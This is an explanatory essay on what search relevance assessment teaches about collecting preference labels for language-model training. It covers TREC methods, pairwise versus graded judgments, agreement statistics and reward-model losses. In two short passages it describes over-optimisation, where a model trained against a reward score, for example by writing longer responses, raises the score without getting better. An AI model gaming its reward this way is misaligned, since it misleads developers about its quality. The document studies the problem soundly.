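# What search relevance assessment teaches about collecting preference labels for language models

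## Relevance judgments, click logs and preference labels

Relevance assessment is the practice of asking people whether a document answers a search request. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have used it since the 1960s to measure how well search systems work. Preference labelling is a newer practice that developers of large language models use to shape how their models respond. A person, or sometimes another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. In both practices, the recorded opinion can depend on more than the thing being judged. Search researchers have spent some sixty years measuring that problem. How much of their work applies to preference labels depends on how closely each part of preference labelling resembles its counterpart in relevance assessment.

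### Judging documents

The tradition of search evaluation begins with Cyril Cleverdon, librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, whose two projects ran from 1958 to 1966. The first compared four indexing schemes and deliberately avoided relevance judgments, as Robertson (2008) recounts in *On the history of evaluation in IR*. Cleverdon asked a paper's author for the question that had prompted the work, then checked whether a search on that question found the paper. Critics called the questions unrealistic and objected that the test measured only recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and ignored precision, the share of the found documents that are relevant.

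Cranfield 2 met the last two objections by collecting judgments. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes the procedure. For each of about 200 recent papers, an author wrote a question summing up the problem the paper addressed and rated each of its references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against each of the roughly 220 questions and went back to the authors with anything further that looked relevant. Cleverdon used a single judge for each question because earlier projects had found it very difficult to get groups of judges to agree.

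The result was a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a set of search requests (topics), and relevance judgments linking the documents to the topics. Anyone with a copy can feed the topics to a search system and score the ranked lists it returns (its run) without involving users.

Checking every document against every question meant about 300,000 comparisons at Cranfield, and the number grows with the collection. The Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, found a way round this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run it every year since 1992. NIST sends documents and topics to research groups, the groups send back runs, and paid assessors judge only the pool, usually the union of the top results from several runs. The 1999 collection, TREC-8, held about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which makes some 26 million possible pairs. Assessors judged 86,830 of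 them, by the count that Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) give in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*

*The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) is the proceedings of TREC's latest completed edition, and NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) lists seven tasks for the next. In one of them, AutoJudge, teams use language models to produce the relevance labels, and their systems are ranked by how well those labels correlate with human ones.

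### One search request

A topic from TREC-COVID shows what an assessor sees and records. TREC-COVID, described in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021), tested search over the fast-growing literature on Covid-19 in five rounds between April and July 2020. Topic 46 was added in the last round, just after a major trial of the steroid dexamethasone was published. It consisted of the short query "dexamethasone coronavirus", a full question asking what evidence there was for the drug as a treatment, and a narrative explaining that studies of benefits, adverse effects and particular groups of patients all counted as relevant.

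In that round, 28 teams submitted 126 runs over 191,175 articles. The organisers pooled the top articles from some of the runs and passed them to assessors with medical or biological training. Assessors worked on a web page that showed the topic, the list of articles and the article being judged. They labelled an article relevant if it answered the question on its own, partially relevant if it needed other information beside it, and not relevant otherwise. They did not have to read the whole article, and the organisers expected them to judge about 50 an hour.

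Topic 46 ended up with 680 judged articles: 91 fully relevant, 109 partially relevant and 480 not relevant. At the assumed pace, judging them would take under fourteen hours. Each judgment is stored as one line in a file, with the topic number, the round, the article's identifier and a 0, 1 or 2. The line doesn't record the assessor's name, reasons or doubts. Most measures treat an article with no line as not relevant.

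### Turning judgments into scores

Two measures turn such a file into a score for a run. Average precision is the sum of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document, divided by the number of relevant documents known for the topic. A relevant document the system never returned therefore contributes zero. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system puts them at ranks 2 and 3, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58. Researchers usually report the mean over all topics.

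Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) uses graded judgments. To score the top documents in a ranking, it keeps the first document's grade as it is, divides each later grade by the base-2 logarithm of the document's rank, and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering. In one of Sanderson's examples, a list with grades 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 scores about 0.9. The same five documents in reverse order score about 0.7.

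Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It equals the number of pairs of systems that both rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exact opposites. If two rankings of five systems differ only by a swap of two neighbours, nine of the ten pairs agree and tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

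Tau matters so much in this literature because researchers use test collections, as Voorhees explains in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, to compare the relative effectiveness of retrieval methods. They don't claim that a score of 0.58 means anything by itself. On this view, two assessors may disagree about many documents, and the disagreement does harm only if it changes which system scores higher.

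### Clicks as cheap labels

A search engine can collect click logs without paying assessors. A click log records what people typed, what the engine showed them and which results they opened. Sanderson reports that researchers comparing versions of the ranking on one academic search engine observed behaviour on more than 20,000 queries in a month. Clicks can stand in for relevance judgments, but only after some cleaning. Automated programs fill logs with queries that no person typed, and one research group discarded every session with more than 100 queries. A harder problem is that people click on high-ranked results partly because they are high-ranked.

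For that reason, Thorsten Joachims and his colleagues proposed treating a click as a comparison between results rather than as a judgment that a document is relevant. If a user skips the first result and clicks on the second, the second is probably more relevant than the first. Such comparisons became training data for learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that fits a ranking function to labelled examples. They also have the same form as preference labels, which record that one response was judged better than another for a given request.

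### From a preference to a trained model

Preference labels feed a training method that its developers named reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes as the standard recipe the one that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train a model to answer requests, where a raw language model would merely continue the text. They then collect preference labels on its responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Finally they have the language model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. (Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train on the labelled pairs directly.)

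Lambert illustrates style with a prompt in which a user asks how to sleep better. One response is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a dark, quiet room. Another gives much the same advice at greater length, under headings, with a numbered list for tonight and bullet points for daily habits. Suppose a developer samples both from its model and shows them to an annotator, who picks the longer one. The interface may also ask how strongly the annotator prefers it. A five-point scale has a midpoint for ties, while the eight-point scale Anthropic used in early work forces a choice. Anthropic still reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training its reward model, which left only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

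A preference label doesn't show whether the chosen response is good, because the annotator picks the better of the two even when both are right or both are wrong.

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has some positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, turns this into

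P(A beats B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities. A reward score has no natural zero, whereas the 0 in a TREC judgment file has a fixed meaning.

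The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each labelled pair, training lowers −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly affect training most. In the sleep example, training raises the score of the long response relative to the short one. The label does not record whether the annotator liked the advice, the headings or the length, so the reward model can learn to favour any of them.

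### Matching the parts

| Search | Preference labels | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Prompt | A TREC topic spells out what counts as an answer; a prompt seldom does |
| Document | Response | The document existed before the request; the model writes the response to order |
| Pool | Candidate responses | A pool mixes the output of many systems; candidates often come from the model in training or its close relatives |
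| Relevance judgment | Preference label | Assessors usually grade one document against the topic; annotators compare two responses |
| Click | Copying an answer, or a thumbs-up | People click before they have read the document, and copy or rate after seeing the response |

The two fields also differ in who does the judging. TREC's organisers try to have the person who wrote a topic judge its documents, reasoning that the writer knows best what they were looking for. In preference collection, people disagree about whether the writer of a prompt should label the responses, a question Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring. The concern is that writers may reward a model for agreeing with them. Search assessors face less of that temptation because the documents they judge are not replies to them.

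### Three uses of a label

Cleverdon and TREC built their collections to compare systems, and language model developers also compare systems when they ask people which of two models answers better.

Labels can also be used to train systems. TREC-COVID released its judgments after each round, and teams could use them to train their systems for the next. These systems pulled ahead of those that used neither earlier judgments nor human help, the best of which ranked 33rd by nDCG in the fifth round. Before scoring each new round, Roberts and colleagues removed every article that already had a judgment, so that no team earned credit for returning articles it had already seen labelled.

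RLHF adds a third use, optimising against a learned score, which has no exact match in classic test-collection work. Learning to rank comes closest, but a ranking function can only reorder existing documents. A language model in training generates thousands of new responses that no annotator has seen, and each adjustment moves it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Because the score is at best a stand-in for what people want, Lambert warns of over-optimisation, where training continues to raise the score past the point where higher scores mean better responses. Developers try to limit this by penalising the model for drifting far from where it started.

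The search literature's evidence about rankings of systems cannot by itself show that an error in preference labels is safe to ignore. Suppose annotators slightly prefer long responses. If two models write at similar length, this preference may not change their order, and judged by Kendall's tau it would be harmless. But a model trained against the resulting reward score can raise its score simply by writing longer responses. This is an inference from how the training works.

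### What outsiders can see

TREC publishes nearly everything. Its archive holds close to 500 runs from its main task in the 1990s, along with the topics and judgments, and researchers have repeatedly used it to test TREC's method. Preference collection is mostly closed. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that no open model had yet been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Companies generally buy labels from specialist vendors in weekly batches, under contracts whose default terms often forbid publication. A contract that Lambert estimates at around $500,000 counts as small. The balance between human and model-generated labels in training the newest models is also unknown.

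In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) noted that developers had seldom released reward models or tested them rigorously, even while outsiders were testing the finished chat models intensively. An outside researcher can re-judge a public dataset to estimate how often annotators err, but cannot do this for the labels behind most commercial models.

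## Grading items one at a time or comparing two

The TREC-COVID assessors graded each article by itself, while the annotator in the sleep example picked one of two responses. Collectors of judgments mostly use one of four formats:

- An absolute grade places a single item on a scale, such as "not relevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant".
- A forced choice shows two items and makes the judge pick one. Search researchers call the result a strict preference.
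- A choice with ties adds an option such as "about the same". The result is a weak preference.
- A choice with a stated strength also asks how much better the chosen item is.

Grades can be turned into preferences by treating the item with the higher grade as preferred. Items with the same grade tie, however, which complicates any comparison between grading and pairwise judging.

### Six assessors and 51 queries

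*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) was the first direct comparison of grades and preferences in search. Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages assessed results for 51 queries from the company's search logs, most of them vague ("binghamton", "andie mcdowell"). The top five results from each of three search engines gave about twelve different pages per query. Two assessors judged each query in each of three interfaces, and no assessor saw the same query in more than one interface. The first interface asked for a grade on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. The second forced a choice between two pages, and the third also let the assessor say that one page was "definitely" better. Neither of these two offered a tie option, so that assessors could not avoid hard decisions, but an assessor could mark a page as Bad to remove it from further comparisons.

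When one assessor preferred a page, the other assessor made the same choice with a probability of 0.75 to 0.77. Agreement was only 0.66 to 0.67 when preferences were inferred from each assessor's grades, with ties settled by a simulated coin flip.

The result depends on the coin flip, which assumes that two assessors forced to choose between equally graded pages would agree half the time. Direct preferences keep a significant lead as long as the assumed agreement on ties stays below about 70%. Above 80%, inferred preferences lead. Since assessors agreed on roughly three quarters of all pairs, and equally graded pairs are presumably harder than average, agreement above 80% on those pairs seems unlikely.

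Preferences were also faster, with a median of 2.87 seconds compared with 6.33 for a grade. Some of that gap came from the layout, which kept the preferred page on screen for the next comparison, so the assessor often had only one new page to read. Among judgments in which a page appeared for the first time, the median for preferences was 3.89 seconds, still well below the time for a grade.

Preferences are transitive if a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This held for over 99% of triples overall, and for at least 98% with every assessor. When preferences are transitive, a sorting procedure can infer many of the answers from others. Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, but by sorting and setting aside the Bad pages, the researchers needed only about 40 judgments.

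Reward models depend on transitivity too. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, A must be likely to beat C. The score gaps also add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

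### What changed with crowd workers

In that experiment, one person judged all the pages for a query, so transitivity measured whether people were consistent with themselves. When crowd workers each judge a few pairs, transitivity depends on different people agreeing. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, tested this with twelve TREC queries and twelve documents for each, which makes 66 pairs and 220 triples per query. At least three workers judged each document or pair, and the researchers combined their answers by majority vote. Fleiss' kappa, in the table below, measures agreement among several judges beyond chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

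| | Grades | Forced choice | Choice with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Transitive triples | – | 96% | 75% |
| Mean seconds to decide, after reading | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Mean seconds in total | 24 | 34 | 32 |

Forced choices were still transitive, but most of the speed advantage disappeared. Workers chose between two documents slightly faster than they graded one, but they had to read both, and reading took up most of the time. At these speeds, one worker would need five minutes to grade all twelve documents for a query and about 38 minutes to compare all 66 pairs.

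Ties often broke transitivity, which held in only 32% of triples with at least two ties. These failures don't necessarily mean that workers judged badly. A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with each difference too small to report but the combined difference obvious. Hui and Berberich also found that workers disagreed most about whether a difference was large enough to count. When Hui and Berberich merged the two "better" options, leaving only "tie" and "not a tie", kappa fell to 0.07.

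More recent work also finds disagreement about when to call a tie. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a language model's choices between responses with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the model nor the person called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time, so most of their disagreement was about what counted as a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never called a tie and others did so in up to a quarter of comparisons. Ratings varied even more, with one annotator giving the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another doing so 81% of the time.

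Forcing raters to choose a winner means they don't have to decide how close two items must be to count as a tie, but it also records real ties as wins. If a reward model is trained only on wins and losses, nothing in its data separates these wins from clear ones.

### Comparing only the best answers

Grading items one at a time takes little work, but it separates good items poorly. In TREC's 2019 task on conversational search, assessors gave the top grade to 55 passages for one question about foods high in iron. One of these passages listed nine kinds of food, while another named only red meat and egg yolks.

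Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, used the existing grades to discard weak passages and comparisons to order the rest. Discarding the weak passages reduced 29,350 graded passages to 2,673 candidates for 173 questions. The researchers first ran a knockout tournament themselves, which took about 2,500 comparisons and 27 hours to find one best answer per question.

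The researchers used a more forgiving procedure for crowd workers. They paired each candidate at random with seven or eight others and dropped those that failed to win a majority. Once nine or fewer remained, workers compared every pair, and the five with the most wins became the top five. This took 15,349 judgments and cost just under $3,900. The crowd and the researchers chose the same best answer for only 36% of the questions, but the researchers' choice was among the crowd's top five for 82%.

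The extra detail changed how systems compared. Under nDCG with the original grades, one system built on a neural language model scored 15% higher than a traditional one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Clarke and colleagues instead measured how closely each ranking matched an ideal ordering with the crowd's top five first, the gap grew to 97% and was highly significant. Part of the finer ordering may come from the instructions, which told workers to break ties first by choosing the passage with less extraneous information, then by choosing the better formatted one.

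Preference collection for language models often starts where this procedure ends, with two responses that would both earn a high grade. Comparing responses is most useful in that situation.

### The same responses, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of seven options: the first or the second response was slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair and explained their choices in writing.

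Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response, a difference that the five-point scale had missed. The two kinds of label still mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference score.

The annotators saw both responses while rating each one, so this was not quite a test of grading items one at a time. *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model that isolates sounds in recordings, also had people rate two outputs side by side and then choose between them. It found that an output received lower ratings when it appeared next to a better one. Rating and then choosing took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for choosing alone.

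Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0. A model trained only on wins and losses scored 91.5, and one that also used the stated strength of each preference scored 92.7. Ratings and preferences therefore did about equally well when training used the strengths. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences with strengths scored 93.7, which suggests that each kind of label held some information the other lacked.

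Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped the ratings in their successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected 40,476 pairs with the same seven options, covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages besides English. They also stopped using RewardBench, partly because the best models now scored above 95% and partly because formatting revealed some of the answers. The near-tie between ratings and preferences thus rests on one dataset and a benchmark that the same researchers no longer use.

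### Are pairs easier for language model responses?

The search experiments are often summed up as "pairs are easier, so collect pairs". Search researchers worried about the number of pairs, but that objection often doesn't apply to language models, because a preference dataset often has just two responses per prompt and one comparison replaces two grades. At the speeds Hui and Berberich measured, the comparison would take 34 seconds and the two grades 48. The argument for pairs also assumes short items, a shared idea of what "better" means and transitive judgments, and these assumptions hold less well for language models.

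Long responses take much longer to compare than the three seconds assessors need to judge some web pages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare pairs of long responses to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. Each choice took an average of 419 seconds, and agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. The time rose by only 9% when annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, because reading and weighing the responses already took most of the effort.

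The researchers used the marks to have a model revise the passages that annotators disliked in its responses, then trained it to prefer each revision to the previous version. Human judges rated this model above one trained on the choices alone, though they made only 263 comparisons across all the models tested, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. When responses are long, recording only a choice may be a poor use of the time annotators spend reading, even though it is the easiest label to record.

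The assumption that annotators share a criterion fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a user has missed three loan repayments and asks what will happen next. Response A is long, polite, correct and complete. Response B is shorter and kinder, but doesn't mention that the lender may go to court. The HelpSteer2 guidelines rank following instructions first, correctness second, then formatting and clarity, and under them an incomplete answer counts as less correct. An annotator who follows them should choose A. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people instead chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and a worried borrower might well choose B. Comparing the responses doesn't settle how much kindness should count against completeness. Separate grades for correctness and tone would at least record both, and the developer could then decide how to weigh them.

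Mixed criteria can also break transitivity, even when every annotator is consistent. A third response, C, might be a blunt list that is shorter than B and correct but incomplete. One annotator cares most about correctness and ranks the responses A, C, B. Another cares most about kindness and ranks them B, A, C. A third cares most about brevity and ranks them C, B, A. A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these votes are equal, so a reward model trained on the votes would rate the three responses equally good, which none of the annotators believes.

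Circular preferences involve at least three responses, so they can't be detected in a dataset with one pair per prompt. The transitivity that Carterette and colleagues found is therefore hard to check in most preference data.

Comparison may also draw attention to the wrong features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had language models judge responses only on how well they followed instructions. Assertive, wordy or flattering writing swayed the models more when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. When comparing, they also tended to pick a winner even if the responses were equally good. These results are for language models, but human annotators could plausibly behave the same way. If they have to choose between equally good responses, they may decide on style because it is the most visible remaining difference.

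### What a stated strength is worth

In the 2008 experiment, a "definitely better" label was a fairly good sign of which page a second assessor would prefer, but a poor sign of how strongly. When one assessor called a page definitely better, the second preferred the same page, whether definitely or not, 81 to 87% of the time, compared with about 72% after an ordinary preference. The second assessor also called it definitely better only 13 to 25% of the time, depending on which of the two pages it was. No two assessors ever called opposite pages definitely better.

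*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a similar pattern among ten participants who judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and in 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeated judgments, the gap could be due to chance.

A larger test on HelpSteer3 can't show that strong preferences are reliable, because the dataset excludes pairs with large disagreements. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets aside one annotator per pair and, where the others agree, checks whether that annotator chose the same response. Agreement was 96% when the others had expressed weak preferences and 100% when they had expressed stronger ones. But the dataset's creators kept only three judgments per pair and removed pairs whose judgments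 lay more than two steps apart on a scale from −3 to 3. The 100% follows from this rule, since if two annotators both answered 2, a third who answered −1 would have caused the pair's removal.

Annotators may also learn different habits from their employers. In HelpSteer3, most labels from the vendor that handled English and code were near "better" for one response or the other. Labels from the vendor that handled other languages clustered around zero after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences between responses. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right.

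It matters, then, how training uses the numbers. Let m be 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better. Two common loss functions are

Margin loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin loss uses m as a distance. For a "much better" pair whose scores are already 3 apart, the loss is still 0.69, so training keeps pushing them further apart. The scaled loss uses m as a weight, as if the pair appeared m times in the data, and at the same gap it is 0.15. If strong labels predict which response is better more reliably than how much better it is, using m as a weight is safer. The HelpSteer2 results fit this, since the reward model trained with the margin loss scored 91.5 on RewardBench, no better than one that ignored preference strength, while the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

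Margins have had mixed results elsewhere. Meta used them for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, and Lambert reports that no standard practice has emerged. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested a fixed margin in a method that trains directly on labelled pairs, using a reward model to compare each model with the same model trained without the margin. The margin made almost no difference for a small model, which won 50.6% of comparisons, while a larger model won 54.8%.

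*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing preference strengths across people. It sorts the comparisons within a group, such as one annotator's labels, from strongest to weakest and uses only that order. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds and quick answers signalled strong preferences, it needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Applied to stated strengths, the same idea would stop an annotator who often says "much better" from counting for more than a cautious one.

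## How much assessors disagree, and why

Annotators differ in how readily they say "much better", and they also disagree about which response is better, just as search assessors disagree about which documents are relevant. Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* that the first retrieval test on record, in the early 1950s, collapsed because two competing groups could not agree on relevance. Later researchers measured the disagreement, but the statistics they used can give very different values for the same judgments.

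### Three statistics for one table

Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, a page from a textbook on retrieval, gives an example in which two assessors judge the same 400 documents:

| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: relevant | 300 | 20 |
| First assessor: not relevant | 10 | 70 |

Percentage agreement is the share of documents that received the same label from both, here (300 + 70)/400, or 92.5%.

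Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors called relevant divided by the number that at least one called relevant, here 300/330, or 0.91. It ignores the documents that both rejected.

Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance. The first assessor called 80% of the documents relevant and the second 77.5%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.225 = 66.5% of documents. They actually agreed on 92.5%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.925 − 0.665)/(1 − 0.665), or 0.78.

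These values are fairly close because most of the documents in the example are relevant, but in many pools most documents are irrelevant. Suppose two assessors judge 100 documents, both accept 2, each accepts 3 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 92. Percentage agreement rises to 94%, while overlap falls to 0.25 and kappa to 0.37. *Relevance similarity* reports kappas from about zero to 0.81 for two groups of six evaluators, in a table whose caption calls the scores "paradoxically low" given how often the evaluators agreed.

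Verbal labels for kappa vary. Stanford NLP treats anything below 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation, whereas HelpSteer2-Preference calls 0.489 "moderate".

Overlap has no natural counterpart for preference labels, because neither response corresponds to "relevant", but percentage agreement and kappa both work. If each response wins about half the time, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is twice the percentage agreement minus one. Carterette and colleagues measured 75 to 77% agreement for forced choices between web pages, which by that formula is a kappa of about 0.5. Hui and Berberich found a similar kappa with crowd workers.

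### The record in search

Lesk and Salton (1968), Burgin (1992) and Voorhees (2000) each had new assessors re-judge documents as relevant or not relevant. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) list those results beside those from their own study in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*.

| Study | Length of the request, in words | Grades | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
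| Lesk and Salton | 100 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Burgin | 30 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Voorhees | 88 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Parry and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 0.15 |

Most of the drop in agreement in the last row comes from the number of grades. With four grades, two assessors count as disagreeing if one calls a passage "highly relevant" and the other calls it "perfectly relevant". When Parry and colleagues merged the four grades into two, overlap was between 0.45 and 0.48, near the top of the older range. The 0.15 is also uncertain because their detailed table shows identical values for four-grade overlap and four-grade kappa in every comparison that includes the original assessor, so one of those columns may be a copying error.

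The new study used the 43 topics of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, taken from Bing's query logs. Each topic is a query such as "do goldfish grow", with no description or narrative. Eight academics who work on retrieval served as the new assessors, two to a topic. They judged every passage that the original assessor had placed above the lowest grade and a sample of the rest, about 1,125 passages each. They knew someone had judged the passages before but did not see the earlier grades.

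The new assessors agreed with each other more than with the original one. On two grades, kappa was 0.34 to 0.47 between the two new assessors and 0.28 to 0.31 when the original judgments were included. Since the new assessors shared a profession and working conditions, some of the disagreement probably comes from the setting in which people judge. The new assessors also tended to be stricter, often lowering the original grade by one step.

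### Assessors who contradict themselves

Disagreement between two assessors would be easier to interpret if each were self-consistent. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) checked this without new judgments in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*. TREC collections contain many duplicates, because news agencies resend stories and websites copy one another. The researchers used a text-similarity score to find pairs of near-identical documents that the same assessor had judged for the same topic. Manual checks showed that about 3% of the pairs were not duplicates.

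Assessors using a two-grade scale gave contradictory labels to 15 to 19% of the pairs in which they had called at least one copy relevant. With three grades, the figure reached 24% in one collection. Most contradictions on the three-grade scale were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", and few assessors rejected one copy and called the other highly relevant.

These percentages leave out pairs that the assessor rejected both times, so the rate across all duplicates would be lower. Leaving them out makes the percentages easy to compare with the older studies. If 15 to 19% of the remaining pairs are contradictory, assessors' overlap with themselves is 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 between different people. Self-contradiction is common, but it seems too rare to explain most of the disagreement between assessors. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester,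 Aly and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports much stronger disagreement between assessors than within them, on a different collection.

Assessors contradicted themselves more often when more documents separated the two copies of a document. In the TREC-6 collection, contradictory pairs were 133 documents apart on average, compared with 32 for consistent pairs. Contradictory pairs were farther apart in all five sets of judgments that Scholer and colleagues examined, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Assessors were also more consistent when they saw similar documents in between, perhaps because these reminded them of their earlier decision. Either assessors forget what they decided or their idea of relevance shifts as they read.

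The contradictions were also concentrated in certain topics. About a quarter of the web topics with enough duplicates to test had more contradictions than chance would produce, and in those topics assessors contradicted themselves on 36 to 79% of pairs.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two annotators disagree about the responses to the borrower who has missed three loan repayments. One chooses response A, which is complete, and the other chooses response B, which is kinder. One of them may have made a mistake, perhaps by overlooking that B never mentions court. They may have read the request differently, one as a question about the law and the other as a plea for reassurance. They may have read it the same way, but one values kindness more than the other does. Or one of them may have no settled opinion and would choose the other response tomorrow.

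One label from each annotator looks the same in all four cases. Asking again, or spelling out the request, should give different results:

| Source | The same person judges again | Both people get a fuller request |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Little changes |
| Different readings | Repeats the choice | Disagreement shrinks |
| Different tastes | Repeats the choice | Disagreement stays |
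| No settled opinion | The choice varies | The choice may still vary |

No study has run both tests on one set of preference labels, but several have published cases that fit one row or another.

One person probably made a slip in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, by rating the same response 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The response merely repeated the user's words. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that many annotations don't record real preferences, infer that this person did not read the response properly the first time.

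Differences in how assessors read a request show most clearly when they write down what they thought it meant, as Parry and colleagues asked theirs to do. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone who wanted to know how the speech disorder would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and needed only the specific types, and this assessor rejected almost everything else. Agreement among these two and the original assessor was close to chance.

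Assessors can also agree about the request and still interpret the grades differently. Two assessors of the query "is cdg airport in main paris" both wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, but only one gave partial credit to passages that merely placed the airport near Paris. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar split among medical students judging health pages. One student rated pages about differential diagnosis, which compare the possible causes of a symptom, as "somewhat relevant", and another rated them as irrelevant.

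Differences in taste are harder to isolate. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The prompts ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, with most in the middle, where people were likely to disagree. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Participants with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

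Such patterns suggest real differences in outlook, because mistakes would not vary with education or politics. But the patterns are weak. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. No one rated a prompt twice, so we can't tell from the data how much of the remaining variation was stable.

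The most striking case of a rater without a settled opinion is again from PRISM. A user wrote "Hello" and the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. One person rated that exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from opinion research for an answer given without holding a view. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person builds on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Their example is a neutral answer to whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. One person rated it 87 and later 54, possibly because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

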